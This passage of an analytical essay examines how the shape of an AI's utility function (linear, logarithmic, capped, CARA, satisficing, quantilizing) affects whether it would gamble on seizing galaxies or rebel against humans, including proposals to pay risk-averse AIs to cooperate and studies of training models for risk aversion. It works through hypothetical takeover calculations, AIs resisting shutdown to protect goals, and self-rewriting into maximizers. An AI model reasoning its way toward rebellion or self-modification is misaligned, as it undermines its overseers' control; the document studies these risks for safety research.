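Risk alone would have to be very high to keep a civilization with logarithmic utility at home. Suppose such a civilization controls one star and could win the galaxy, but would fall back to the sunlight that one planet catches if it failed. It would gain 25.3 units of utility or lose 21.5, so it would try at any chance of failure below about 54%. An early attempt would probably use up only a few probes, which makes staying at home even harder to explain.

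The explanation also has to hold for every civilization old enough to have filled the galaxy, since one exception would be enough to fill it. Vallstrom answers that evolution pushes all of them towards cooperation, but then cooperation explains more than diminishing returns do. He offers this as a possibility, and if civilizations were rare, there would be no paradox to explain.

### Paying an AI not to rebel

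The test case assumes that an AI which doesn't try for more keeps what it has. People who build AIs could influence what such an AI gets. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that an AI deciding whether to attack humanity would compare the expected utility of cooperating with the utilities of a successful attack and a failed one. An AI that might win but isn't confident of it has more reason to cooperate than an all-powerful one. Shulman suggests building AIs whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy, and making credible promises that narrow the gap between what they would get by cooperating and what they would get by winning.

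The curvature of an AI's utility function greatly affects how much it would accept to cooperate. Suppose an AI that tries to win all 20 billion galaxies has a 50% chance of succeeding and a 50% chance of ending up with one star system. A linear AI would want 10 billion galaxies to give up the attempt. The logarithmic AI would accept about 0.45 of a galaxy (the square root of 20 billion × 10^-11), the raffle AI three star systems, and the CARA AI 1.7 star systems.

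*Risk-Averse AIs*, a Forethought paper by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes making AIs safer by training them towards the CARA utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−aw), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay. In the main example a is 0.01 per dollar, which gives $100 a utility of 0.63 and the whole universe a utility of essentially 1. If a failed rebellion leaves the AI with nothing, a 50% chance of taking over the universe has an expected utility of 0.5. The AI would prefer a 51% chance of receiving $394, because $394 has a utility of 0.9806 and 0.51 × 0.9806 is just over 0.5.

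Let q be the chance that the AI's employers pay up and s the chance that a rebellion succeeds. A payment of x dollars is enough when q × (1 − e^(−ax)) is greater than s, so the employers need to offer more than

(1/a) × ln[q / (q − s)]

With q at 0.51 and s at 0.50, this comes to about $393, or roughly ten cents a day if the AI discounts future pay at 10% a year. If the AI were 90% sure of payment, $82 would be enough. The sum is proportional to 1/a, so an AI with a at one millionth per dollar would need about $3.94 million. Such an AI is nearly risk-neutral about small gambles and would be roughly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a 50% chance of $2,001.

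The formula has no solution when s is greater than q. If the AI thinks it has a 99.9% chance of winning and a 99% chance of being paid, no payment can raise the expected utility of cooperating above 0.99, so the AI rebels. It would do so to improve its odds of getting enough by less than one percentage point, and the size of the universe would barely affect its decision. An AI that already had $800 secured would have a utility of 0.9997 and would gamble that money on a takeover only if its chance of success were above 99.97%.

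Thornley and MacAskill accept that the deal wouldn't deter an AI that was nearly certain to succeed in taking over. They argue that weaker AIs will come first and will be less sure of success, since any apparent chance to take over might be a test. These AIs could earn their pay by revealing their real goals or doing safety research before stronger AIs arrive.

Too much risk aversion causes a different problem. An AI with a risk-aversion coefficient *a* of 1 per dollar would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394, because $10 already brings it close to its maximum utility. With *a* at 0.01 per dollar, it would cooperate.

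Another advantage of CARA for this purpose is that the AI makes the same choices between gambles whether it has $1 or $1 million, because adding wealth to every outcome multiplies each e^(−aw) by the same factor. By contrast, a logarithmic AI becomes more willing to risk a fixed sum for a larger prize as it grows richer. For example, it refuses an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100 if it has less than $200, and accepts if it has more.

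### Objections to the deal

Thornley and MacAskill argue that paying AIs would do little to help a hostile one rebel, because AIs will be advising governments and running companies anyway, and ten cents a day adds little to that power. They compare the payments to the expensive wine a dictator gives his generals, which makes a coup less attractive without making it any easier. A rival could offer the AI the whole universe, but if the AI thought its employers were 51% likely to pay and the rival 50% likely, it would still choose the employers' $394.

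CARA utility is bounded above but not below, so the AI would try very hard to avoid very bad outcomes, and taking over might seem the surest way to prevent them. The paper responds that the AI cares almost as much about softening a catastrophe as about preventing one. In its example, the AI wants blue paperclips and wants to prevent red ones. There is a 20% chance of a disaster that would create 2,000 red paperclips, and a successful takeover would prevent it. If the AI rebels with a 50% chance of success, it faces a 10% chance of the full disaster. If it cooperates, it faces a 9.8% chance of the full disaster and a 10.2% chance of one that it can soften by buying 394 blue paperclips with its pay. The AI narrowly prefers to cooperate. This preference depends on the AI being able to spend its pay in the worlds where the disaster happens.

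A takeover could also protect the AI against surprises. Buying a few paperclips sets off chains of events that might change how many exist in a thousand years. A CARA AI dislikes that uncertainty, and controlling the world would remove it. In an example where a takeover would yield 1,000 paperclips, Thornley and MacAskill calculate that raising the payment from 392.95 to 393.18 paperclips' worth of resources is enough to compensate the AI for this uncertainty, however large it is.

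An intelligent AI might also decide that its attitude to risk is silly. Some kinds of risk aversion become awkward when an agent faces the same gamble many times, because it refuses each one but would accept the whole series. CARA avoids this. A CARA AI compares gambles by the average of e^(−a × change), where lower is better. With a = 0.01, an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100 scores 1.43 and refusing scores 1, so the AI refuses. For independent gambles these averages multiply, so 100 of them score 1.43^100. The AI would therefore refuse the whole series too, even though its chance of losing money overall would be less than one in a thousand. Thornley and MacAskill concede that such preferences seem unwise, but they see no inconsistency that would push an AI to abandon them.

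A commenter on Forethought's proposal makes the more basic objection that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence any chosen preferences. The commenter asks why developers who could make an AI want paperclips in a risk-averse way couldn't also stop it from wanting to fill the universe with paperclips. The paper's answer is that risk aversion is a larger and simpler target. Almost any final goal will do if the value of getting more of it levels off soon enough, and trainers can easily check whether a choice between two gambles fits the formula.

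Risk aversion about money would also have to extend to the AI's final goal. If an AI valued paperclips linearly, knew that each dollar buys the same number of them, and acted rationally, it couldn't be risk-averse about dollars. Training that makes it risk-averse must therefore change its goal, its beliefs or its rationality. Thornley and MacAskill conjecture that the goal would change, because false beliefs and irrational choices would hurt the AI's performance in the rest of its training.

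### Whether training on small gambles carries over to large ones

Developers can offer an AI a real choice between $40 and a gamble for $100, but they can't safely offer it a real chance to take over the universe. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained language models to be risk-averse in choices with prizes of up to $100, then tested whether they stayed risk-averse when prizes were up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Each test offered a safe option, analogous to cooperating for pay, and a risky option with a higher average payoff, analogous to rebelling.

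Before training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chose the safe option in about 2% of these tests. Its score afterwards depended on the method:

| Training method | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Activation steering (adjusting the model's internal signals as it runs) | 39% |
| Direct preference optimization (training on pairs of better and worse answers) | 52% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of the desired answer) | about 70% |
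| Tie training | about 70% |

The researchers saw similar effects in a smaller and a larger Qwen model and in Gemma and Llama models. They also trained a reward model, which scores answers instead of writing them. It ranked risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives 99.6% of the time, which suggests that recognizing the right attitude to risk is easier than acting on it.

The stakes in these tests went beyond any a real AI would face. In the test questions, $10^70 counts as 10^60 times whatever $10 billion buys today. At $100 a tonne, $10 billion buys about 10^14 grams of iron ore, so $10^70 would be worth 10^74 grams. All the stars within reach hold about 10^56 grams, by Ord's upper estimate. A model that was risk-averse across the whole tested range would therefore have been risk-averse about every prize an AI could actually win.

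An AI that chose the safe option 70% of the time, independently each time, would have only about a 3% chance of cooperating in ten tempting situations in a row. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the effect isn't yet consistent enough to serve as a reliable failsafe. The models they tested are also much smaller than the ones that might one day threaten a takeover, and they had nothing at stake when they answered questions about gambles.

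*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) tested training meant to give a model a lasting character trait, using Qwen and Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion parameters. It found that this training can instil risk aversion that carries over to unfamiliar situations, and that the amount of training text mattered far more than any other factor tested. It leaves open whether the resulting preferences are coherent enough for people to make deals with such a model.

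Larger models already show some risk aversion. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured the share of a gamble's average value that a model would give up to avoid the risk. For Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, this share rose from about 5% at the lowest stakes to about 15% at $10 million. It rose from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from zero to about 8% for GPT 5.6 Sol. The researchers aren't sure why caution grows with the stakes, but suggest that the models may be copying human patterns in their training data.

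These models are much less cautious than Thornley and MacAskill's example AI. An AI with a = 0.01 would value an even chance of $10 million or nothing at only $69 (ln 2 ÷ 0.01), giving up more than 99.99% of the gamble's average value. Even with a at one millionth, it would accept about $693,000 instead of the gamble, giving up 86%. A model that gives up 15% at $10 million could be much more cautious at the scale of galaxies, or no more cautious, because many different utility functions fit the same few measurements.

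## Goals that a finite amount can fully achieve

An AI with a bounded goal can always get a little closer to its ceiling, but a finite amount fully achieves a capped goal, and more adds nothing directly. For example, an AI that wants at least a million paperclips has all it wants once a million exist, which would take about a tonne of iron at a gram each. If the AI's utility is 1 when it meets its goal and 0 when it doesn't, its expected utility is its chance of meeting the goal, so another galaxy matters to it only if it raises that chance.

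If the AI wants exactly a million paperclips, it fails if there is even one too many. If it wants no red paperclips anywhere, its goal may already be fully achieved, because nobody has made any yet, and the situation can only get worse. This second goal gives an AI far more reason to expand than the others do, though it sounds just as modest.

### Spare copies

Suppose an AI wants at least a million paperclips to last as long as the stars do. It stores a full million at each of several sites, and each site has an independent 1% chance of losing its paperclips. With ten sites, the chance that all of them fail is 0.01^10, or 10^-20. An eleventh site would cut that to 10^-22, which raises the AI's chance of success by only about 10^-20.

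Suppose this AI faces the standard test case, and that a star system has room for one independent site and a galaxy for ten. The AI would gain at most 10^-20 from success and lose about 0.01 from failure, so it would break even at a failure risk of about 10^-18. It would refuse a one-in-a-billion chance of failure even though success would bring it 20 billion galaxies.

Real sites would not fail independently, because a war could destroy every site in a galaxy at once. If the chance of that is one in a million, adding sites within the galaxy never gets the risk below one in a million. Ten more sites in a second galaxy would reduce the risk by about 10^-6, provided that galaxies fail separately. Ten in a third would reduce it by about another 10^-12, and ten in a fourth by about 10^-18. The AI would want these galaxies for their distance from home, not their matter. It would need only one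 probe and ten tonnes of iron in each, and could leave the remaining stars alone.

Some failures would affect every galaxy at once. If the AI has misunderstood what counts as a paperclip, it will make the same mistake everywhere, and a billion spare copies will be as worthless as the original. More thought might uncover the mistake, and so might asking whoever set the goal, which would take fewer resources than settling another galaxy.

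An AI that wants exactly a million paperclips can end up with too many if it builds a backup. A reserve factory in Andromeda should make paperclips only if the originals are gone, but signals from the Milky Way take more than two million years to arrive. If the factory starts up because the signals have stopped, but only the transmitter has failed, there will be two million paperclips.

### Checking the count

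In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom returns to the AI that never stops checking its paperclips, this time with a target of exactly a million. The AI might have miscounted or have false memories, so it may always expect to do better by building more equipment to check its count than by stopping. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading-group guide to the book, makes the same argument about an AI that wants only ten paperclips.

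One small computer could recount the AI's million objects enough times to remove almost all doubt about the total. Suppose the AI starts with a 1% doubt that it has a million, and each recount has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong. One recount that confirms the total cuts the doubt to about 10^-5, and six cut it to about 10^-20.

As with the sites, extra recounts add much only if they are independent. If the same faulty camera supplies the images for every recount, the sixth adds almost nothing to the first. Bostrom's worry about false memories raises the same problem. An AI that suspects someone of feeding it false images can't settle the matter by examining those images, even with a galaxy's worth of computers, so it would need new kinds of evidence. A galaxy might help it find some, though nobody knows how much, so the gain is probably very small but not exactly zero.

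If the goal is at least a million, a simpler remedy is to make ten more batches, which use ten tonnes of iron. Then it won't matter whether the first batch was short.

### Defence

Other agents are a bigger threat to most capped goals than miscounting is. People might switch the AI off before it finishes, or melt its paperclips down afterwards. So even an AI that wants just a few trillion paperclips might decide that the surest way to get them is to make sure nobody can interfere.

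The resources an AI needs for defence depend on how strong its rivals are, not on how large its goal is. Suppose an AI that wants only to keep a tonne of paperclips faces a rival with a billion galaxies, and its chance of surviving a war equals its share of their combined galaxies. With one galaxy, its chance is about one in a billion, and each further galaxy adds about another billionth. It would have a reason to gather hundreds of millions of galaxies to protect its paperclips.

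An AI that wants only a fixed number of paperclips also has ways to survive that take fewer resources. It could hide the paperclips, or offer a rival something to leave them alone, and a rival that wants galaxies gives up almost nothing by sparing a tonne of iron. One commenter on Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) suggests that an AI with limited wants might avoid trying to take over the world, because the attempt would arouse opposition and might lead to its defeat.

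### When another galaxy makes success less likely

An AI with a single capped goal doesn't mind the launch energy, since it has no other use for it. The only costs that count are the ones that make its goal more likely to fail, so it should take another galaxy when

reduction in the chance of failure from having the galaxy > increase in the chance of failure from going to get it

Suppose each expedition has a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing the loss of all the paperclips, because it provokes someone or because the colony's aims drift and it comes back to attack. If the AI already has ten independent sites, an eleventh lowers the chance of losing everything by 10^-20, but the expedition raises it by 10^-12, a hundred million times as much, so the AI stays at home. If there is a one-in-a-million chance of losing a whole galaxy, a second galaxy lowers the risk by 10^-6, which easily justifies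 the expedition. A third lowers it by about 10^-12, which only just matches the risk the expedition adds, and a fourth isn't worth fetching. Sending expeditions to all 20 billion galaxies would carry a total risk of about 2%.

Suppose an AI has one galaxy and can try to get all 20 billion, at the risk of being left with only a star system. If it wants only that a million paperclips should have existed at some time, nobody can undo its success once it has made them, so its choice matters only if it is mistaken about having made them. Suppose it gives this a probability of one in a billion. If it is mistaken, its chance of finding and repairing the mistake is 90% with a star system, 99% with one galaxy and 99.9% with all 20 billion. The risk at which it would break even by trying for all of them is (99.9 − 99) / (99.9 − 90), or about 9%.

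So this AI would accept a 9% chance of losing its galaxy to improve its overall chance of success by about 10^-11. A cap makes the gain from expansion tiny, but it can make the loss equally tiny. Then the AI will stay put only if it cares about something else. Caring about a promise to stay even a millionth as much as it cares about the paperclips would be more than enough.

### Settling for good enough

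An AI that keeps recounting is still maximizing its chance of success. Perhaps designers could build one that stops when its prospects are good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. In Armstrong's example, the AI's utility is the number of paperclips and its target is an expected utility of 9. Once it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips, it has met its target, so it neither makes more nor keeps recounting them.

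Armstrong doubts that a satisficer, an agent that aims only for a good enough outcome, would remain one if it could rewrite itself. For any utility function U, an agent that maximizes U will on average do at least as well by U as a satisficer, because the maximizer always takes the option with the highest expected U and the satisficer sometimes doesn't. The satisficer could therefore reach its target by turning itself into a maximizer, and this may be its easiest plan if the rewrite is simple and every other plan is complicated. Armstrong makes an exception for cases where other agents would punish it for being a maximizer.

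A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself as a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9 or turn them down for 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so her expected total at the start is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would hold out for 10, and her expected total would be exactly 9, so she rewrites herself. Another commenter noted that she wouldn't need to if she chose a whole strategy at the start and stuck to it, though she would then be acting like a maximizer.

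Whether an AI wants ever more galaxies depends heavily on which quantity its designers limit. Armstrong's satisficer limits expected paperclips, so a 10^-100 chance of 10^101 paperclips would satisfy it, since that is 10 on average. If the limit applies to the paperclips themselves, so that the tenth adds no utility, the same gamble is almost worthless. An AI with this capped goal that turned itself into a maximizer would still maximize the capped goal, and would want galaxies only because they slightly raise its chance of reaching the cap. If Armstrong's satisficer turned itself into a maximizer of uncapped paperclips, the new AI would want all 20 billion galaxies.

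Several commenters argued that satisficing is too loosely defined to predict much from. When two plans both reach the target, the rule doesn't pick between them, and one may involve building a machine that keeps gathering resources after the AI has reached its target. Adding rules can produce odd results. Someone proposed that the AI should also never let its expected utility fall below the target later on. The reply was that such an AI would blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the target, because it would then never receive evidence that lowered its expected utility.

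### Choosing at random from the better actions

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a more exact version of settling for good enough, called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts with a list of possible actions and a probability for each, such as the probability that a person would do it. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top 10% or 1%, in proportion to those probabilities.

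An AI that picks from the top 10% is at most ten times as likely to take any given action as one that picks from the whole list. Taylor uses this to show that the expected harm from relying on such an AI is at most ten times the expected harm from picking from the whole list. For the top 1%, the limit is a hundred times. If a person in the AI's place would launch probes at other galaxies one time in a billion, a top-1% quantilizer would do so at most one time in ten million, however many paperclips the launch would yield.

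This also answers part of Armstrong's argument. A satisficer can hand its task to a maximizer because maximizing is a good way to reach a target, but it isn't a good way to quantilize. If people rarely hand their decisions to maximizers, a quantilizer will rarely do so either. This depends on whose actions the list describes, since software engineers at work may fairly commonly write programs that optimize something.

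The protection weakens when the AI makes many choices. If each choice has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a launch, a million choices have about a 10% chance of causing at least one. Taylor finds that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, or when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. If one ordinary action in 10,000 leads to a disaster, a top-1% quantilizer might cause one up to one time in 100. MIRI presents quantilizers as a line of research that needs more work.

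### What theorems about power leave open

Mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to prove that AIs would tend to seek power whatever their goals are. If they had succeeded, capping a goal would achieve little. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that the theorems fall well short of this. Even if power would help with many goals, most agents might not pursue it, let alone pursue so much that humanity permanently lost control. Thorstad says money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he cares about other things too.

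Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015) consider an AI whose total utility is the sum of its utilities for the state of each region of the universe. They prove that the AI will take resources from a region if doing so is feasible and lets it gain more utility elsewhere than the most that region's state can matter to it. An AI with a million paperclips at ten independent sites has at most 10^-20 left to gain anywhere, so the theorem applies only to regions that matter to it less than that. If a region doesn't matter to it at all, any gain elsewhere is enough.

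Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate their result with an AI that values a weighted total of the ones in a universe made of bits, so its goal is linear by construction. A cap on the total wouldn't fit their model, because the model adds up utility region by region. If an AI wanted only a certain number of paperclips, the value of another one in one region would depend on how many there were in the rest. Thorstad lists bounded utility and risk aversion among the familiar ways to stop an agent from ruining one region for the sake of others, along with moral rules against doing so. He thinks anyone who relies on the theorem has to explain why simple remedies like these would fail.

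Thorstad also considers a result by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). They assign each state of the world a reward and show that, under most assignments, an AI does best by keeping its options open. Shutdown is a single state that leads nowhere else, so most assignments favour avoiding it. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents will also accumulate resources, but Thorstad points out that they haven't proved it.

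Thorstad imagines Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the AI can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most assignments of reward favour going in. If the AI would go in, developers have an easy way to make it safe. A clever AI might instead regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but then we can infer little about what an AI will do from the number of states, and the argument about shutdown no longer works.

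Thorstad's objections are strongest against the claim that every goal leads to a takeover. They don't show that capping a goal is enough, since Bostrom's paperclip counter has a bounded utility function and still gains a little by continuing. A remedy that is simple in mathematics may also be hard to train into a real system. Thorstad claims only that the theorems offer no strong support for the argument that AIs will seek power, and he leaves open whether less formal arguments support it better.

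### Goals of preventing something everywhere

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model works very well for one kind of goal that has a maximum score. For example, an AI that wants no red paperclips anywhere can score itself by adding up its failures across all the regions it didn't protect.

Suppose that in each of the 20 billion reachable galaxies there is a one-in-1,000 chance that aliens will arise and make red paperclips, unless the AI gets there first and prevents it. If the AI's utility falls by 1 for every galaxy that contains red paperclips, guarding each galaxy, from the first to the last, raises its expected utility by 0.001. Its utility can't exceed zero, but until it reaches that maximum the AI behaves like a linear AI, and its break-even risk in the standard test case is almost 1.

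A more extreme, all-or-nothing version of the goal gives the AI a utility of 1 if no reachable galaxy contains red paperclips and 0 otherwise. Its chance of success is then 0.999 raised to the power of the number of unguarded galaxies. With one galaxy guarded, this chance is about 10^(-8.7 million). Each further galaxy raises it by a tenth of a percent of its current value, so the later galaxies add far more than the early ones. The AI's expected utility stays close to 0 until it guards nearly every galaxy, so it would risk its home galaxy for almost any chance of doing so.

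| Goal | Gain from one more galaxy, for an AI that holds one | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| At least a million paperclips, with ten independent sites | at most 10^-20 | about 10^-18 |
| As few galaxies with red paperclips as possible | 0.001 | 1 − 5 × 10^-11 |
| No red paperclips in any reachable galaxy | about 10^(-8.7 million) | 1 − 10^(-8.7 million) |

A limit on how bad things can get has the opposite effect to a limit on how good they can get, because an AI near the lower limit has little to lose from a gamble. Moorhouse and MacAskill make a similar point about moral views that set a lower limit on the value of the world. In a world already near that limit, one such view could recommend a gamble with an even chance of adding either any amount of further bad things or enough good things to make up for the existing bad ones. They find this implausible, and think there may be no limit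 to how bad things can get.

If a goal sets no limit on how bad an outcome can be, a small chance of something terrible can outweigh everything else. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that moral views of this kind may favour extinction. Similarly, an AI that hated red paperclips without limit might prefer that nobody, including itself, survive to make any.

### Adding up goods and bads

Many AIs would want some things and hate others, such as an AI that likes blue paperclips and hates red ones. Their choices depend on whether they add up good and bad things jointly or separately. An AI that adds them up jointly subtracts the bads from the goods and applies a bounded function to the result. An AI that adds them up separately applies one bounded function to the goods and another to the bads, then combines the two values.

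Moorhouse and MacAskill compare an outcome with 10 units of good and 1 of bad to an outcome with 5 units of good and none of bad, using the function 1 − e^(−x) for goods and its mirror image for bads. The joint method subtracts bads from goods before applying the function, which gives the mixed outcome 1 − e^(−9), or 0.9999, and the pure outcome 0.993. The separate method applies the functions to goods and bads first and then adds the results. The mixed outcome then gets about 1.000 − 0.632 = 0.368, and the pure one still gets 0.993. So an AI that uses the joint method picks the mixed outcome, and an AI that uses the separate method picks the pure one.

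An AI that counts goods and bads jointly can make up for red paperclips in one galaxy by making blue ones in another. It wants more galaxies until the blue ones comfortably outweigh the red, then has little reason to continue. The change can be abrupt. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future with a million galaxies of goods and a million of bads, which cancel out. Adding one flourishing society around a single star would then lift the future from as good as extinction to close to the best possible.

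An AI that counts goods and bads separately can't compensate like this. In another of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, a civilization fills every star system within reach with good things, except for a total of one system's worth of resources that goes to bad things. If a single system is enough to bring either goods or bads more than halfway to their limit, this civilization misses more than half of the value it could have had. An AI that counted this way would gain almost nothing by filling more galaxies with blue paperclips, but would go to great lengths to eliminate the last few red ones.

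An AI's own colonies might make the red paperclips it wants to prevent. Suppose red paperclips would otherwise appear in one galaxy in 1,000, and a colony would prevent them in 90% of those cases. Each colony then prevents red paperclips in 0.0009 galaxies on average. If one colony in 10,000 drifted from the AI's goal and began making red paperclips, expansion would still be worthwhile. If one in 500 did, colonies would create more than twice as many galaxies with red paperclips as they prevented, and the AI would do better not to expand.

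### Rivals who make what the AI hates

Aliens who want red paperclips would be harder to deal with than aliens who might make some by accident. CARA utility has no lower bound, and a critic of Forethought's proposal for risk-averse AIs argued that if the AI expected a war with such aliens and couldn't bargain with them, extra resources might become more and more valuable to it, which would undo its caution.

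Thornley replied that each extra dollar would still add less value than the one before. If each dollar lets the AI destroy one more red paperclip, then with the example coefficient of 0.01, each dollar adds about 99% as much value as the previous one.

The critic answered that wars may have thresholds. If the winner takes everything, resources are almost useless to the AI until it has enough to stand a chance, and extremely valuable around that point. Suppose the aliens hold 1,000 galaxies and an AI with R galaxies wins with probability R^4 / (R^4 + 1,000^4). The AI's chance of winning is one in a trillion with one galaxy, 6% with 500, 50% with 1,000, and 94% with 2,000. If it cares only about winning, its break-even risk in the standard test case is about 1 − 10^-12, even closer to 1 than the break-even risk of an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible.

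Thornley accepted that this would follow if the AI believed that only victory could reduce the harm. He thinks that belief is unlikely, and that even a fairly small chance of reducing the harm in some other way would restore the AI's risk aversion. He may be right about an AI on Earth that fears losing a few thousand paperclips in a disaster. It is much less clear what an AI could do, short of winning, about a civilization turning whole galaxies red.

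## How the rest of the universe changes a bounded goal

An AI that wants paperclips to exist has no reason to care who makes them. If aliens have already filled distant galaxies with paperclips, the AI starts far along its utility curve before it has made any. The background is how much of the thing an AI values exists regardless of what the AI does. It can make a cautious AI reckless, but it makes no difference to a linear AI, for which each additional paperclip adds the same utility.

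The effect of the rest of the universe depends on what the AI's ceiling applies to. A universe-wide ceiling limits the value of all the paperclips that exist. A difference-making ceiling limits the value of the paperclips the AI adds, which is the total minus the background, the number that would exist if it did nothing. An AI with a difference-making ceiling ignores the background. An AI with a universe-wide ceiling usually has to take it into account, although one with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) utility can ignore any finite background.

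### A small step along a curve

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most bounded moral views have the same practical implications as linear ones. On leading cosmological theories, the observable universe is a tiny fraction of the whole, which may be infinite. They think the universe very likely contains a vast number of alien civilizations, so our descendants could change its total value only slightly. Over such a small change, a smooth curve is almost straight, so value rises almost in proportion to resources.

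If the raffle AI counts all the paperclips in the universe, its utility is (B + R)/(B + R + K), where B is the background, R is what the AI adds and K is one star system's worth. If B is 10^30 galaxies' worth (a made-up figure), the AI's first galaxy adds about 10^-71 units of utility, and its 20 billionth adds only four parts in 10^20 less. With no background, the marginal value of a galaxy would be 4 × 10^20 times as high for an AI holding one galaxy as for an AI holding all 20 billion. When the background is included, the logarithmic AI's utility is ln(B + R), and the marginal value of a galaxy falls by only two parts in 10^20 over the same range.

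The next table gives each AI's break-even risk in the standard test case and the smallest guaranteed amount it would accept instead of a 50-50 gamble between all 20 billion galaxies and one star system. The raffle AI's break-even risk is the linear AI's multiplied by (B + s + K)/(B + 1 + K), where s is the star system it keeps after failing and all quantities are measured in galaxies.

| Background, in galaxies' worth | Break-even risk, raffle AI | Break-even risk, logarithmic AI | Payment, raffle AI | Payment, logarithmic AI |
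|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10^-11 | 0.48 | 3 star systems | 0.45 galaxies |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.97 | 1 galaxy | 141,000 galaxies |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.9995 | 100 galaxies | 1.4 million galaxies |
| 20 billion | almost 1 | almost 1 | 6.7 billion galaxies | 8.3 billion galaxies |
| 10^30 | almost 1 | almost 1 | 10 billion galaxies | 10 billion galaxies |

With a background of 100 galaxies, the raffle AI already accepts a 99% chance of failure, because its own galaxy is only about 1% of the total and losing it hardly matters. But it would still settle for 100 galaxies where a linear AI would demand 10 billion. It becomes nearly linear only when the background is much larger than everything it could win.

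*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) proves a similar result in population ethics. On an additive theory, the value of a world is the sum of the values of the lives in it. The paper shows that many non-additive theories come to agree with additive ones when enough people exist whom our choices don't affect. In the stronger form of the result, ratios between differences in value also come as close as we like to the additive theory's ratios. A break-even risk is such a ratio (the gain from success divided by the gap between success and failure), so it returns to the linear figure.

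Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background population is orders of magnitude larger than the present and near-future human population, and plausibly larger than the population of our future light cone. An earlier version of their paper, *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), applied the argument more tentatively to variable-value views, on which extra lives add less and less as the population grows. Tarsney and Thomas credit Shulman with sketching a similar argument in a 2014 blog post.

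A large background also makes the AI care less about galaxies compared with anything else it wants. With a background of 10^30, all 20 billion galaxies together add about 2 × 10^-61 to the raffle AI's utility. If it also gave a promise to stay home a weight of 10^-50, and the background didn't affect that weight, it would keep the promise. So the same AI could stake its galaxy on a one-in-a-billion chance of winning the rest, yet give up the attempt because of a very weak preference.

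### Why CARA is an exception

A stretch of a curve looks straight only if it is short compared with the distance over which the slope changes. For the raffle and logarithmic functions, that distance grows with the background, B. Economists measure how quickly the slope changes with absolute risk aversion, which is the rate at which the slope falls divided by the slope. It is about 2/(B + R) for the raffle AI and 1/(B + R) for the logarithmic AI, so both become less cautious as B grows.

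The slope of a CARA curve falls at the same proportional rate everywhere. With the risk-aversion coefficient a set to 1 per star system, each extra star system cuts the marginal value to about 37% of what it was, whether the universe contains ten star systems' worth of paperclips or 10^41. This AI's utility is therefore never close to linear across a gain of 20 billion galaxies, however small a fraction of the total that gain is. CARA utility is smooth and bounded, so Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument also depends on the assumption that risk aversion falls towards zero as the total grows.

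A background of size B works like wealth the AI already has, and Forethought notes that a CARA AI doesn't become more willing to take risks as it gets richer. Gains and losses in utility both shrink by the factor e^(−aB), which cancels out of the break-even risk, so the AI would still give up an even chance of everything for a guaranteed 1.7 star systems. The factor cancels even when the AI doesn't know how large the background is, as long as its size is independent of whether the attempt succeeds.

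An AI that only approximately follows CARA could lose this protection. Suppose an AI's utility is 99.9% CARA and 0.1% raffle, with both parts counting every paperclip in the universe. In an empty universe, it behaves much like a CARA AI. With a background of 100 galaxies, or 10^13 star systems, the CARA part is multiplied by e^(−10^13), so only the raffle part affects its choices, and it accepts a 99% chance of failure. Forethought expects real AIs to approximate CARA at best, and thinks that even very loose approximations would make deals possible. That seems right for an AI that cares only about its own wealth, but if the AI cares about a total that includes what aliens make, a discovery in astronomy could make it willing to take such gambles.

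### Not knowing whether anyone else is out there

Nobody knows how much of anything exists beyond the observable universe. Suppose the raffle AI gives probability q to an empty universe and the remaining probability to a background of 10^30 galaxies, and it can make an attempt with a 1% chance of failure. The following steps use only the raffle function and the standard test case, and don't come from a published source:

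- If the universe is empty, success gains it 10^-11 and failure loses it 0.5. The attempt therefore lowers its expected utility by about 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.
- If the background is 10^30 galaxies, success gains it about 2 × 10^-61 and failure loses it about 10^-71. The attempt raises its expected utility by about 2 × 10^-61.
- The AI should try only if q × 0.005 is less than (1 − q) × 2 × 10^-61, so q must be below about 4 × 10^-59.

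That is roughly the chance of correctly calling 194 coin tosses in a row. An AI that was 99.9999% sure of a crowded universe would still behave as if it were alone, because its paperclips matter so much more if it is alone. With a smaller background, q could be higher, but even with 100 galaxies it would have to be below about 2 × 10^-11.

The logarithmic AI would accept a 1% chance of failure in either universe, so its uncertainty about which one it is in matters only at higher risks. At a 60% chance of failure, it would refuse in an empty universe and accept in a crowded one. If it were unsure which it was in, it would accept only if q, the probability that the universe is empty, were below about 10^-21.

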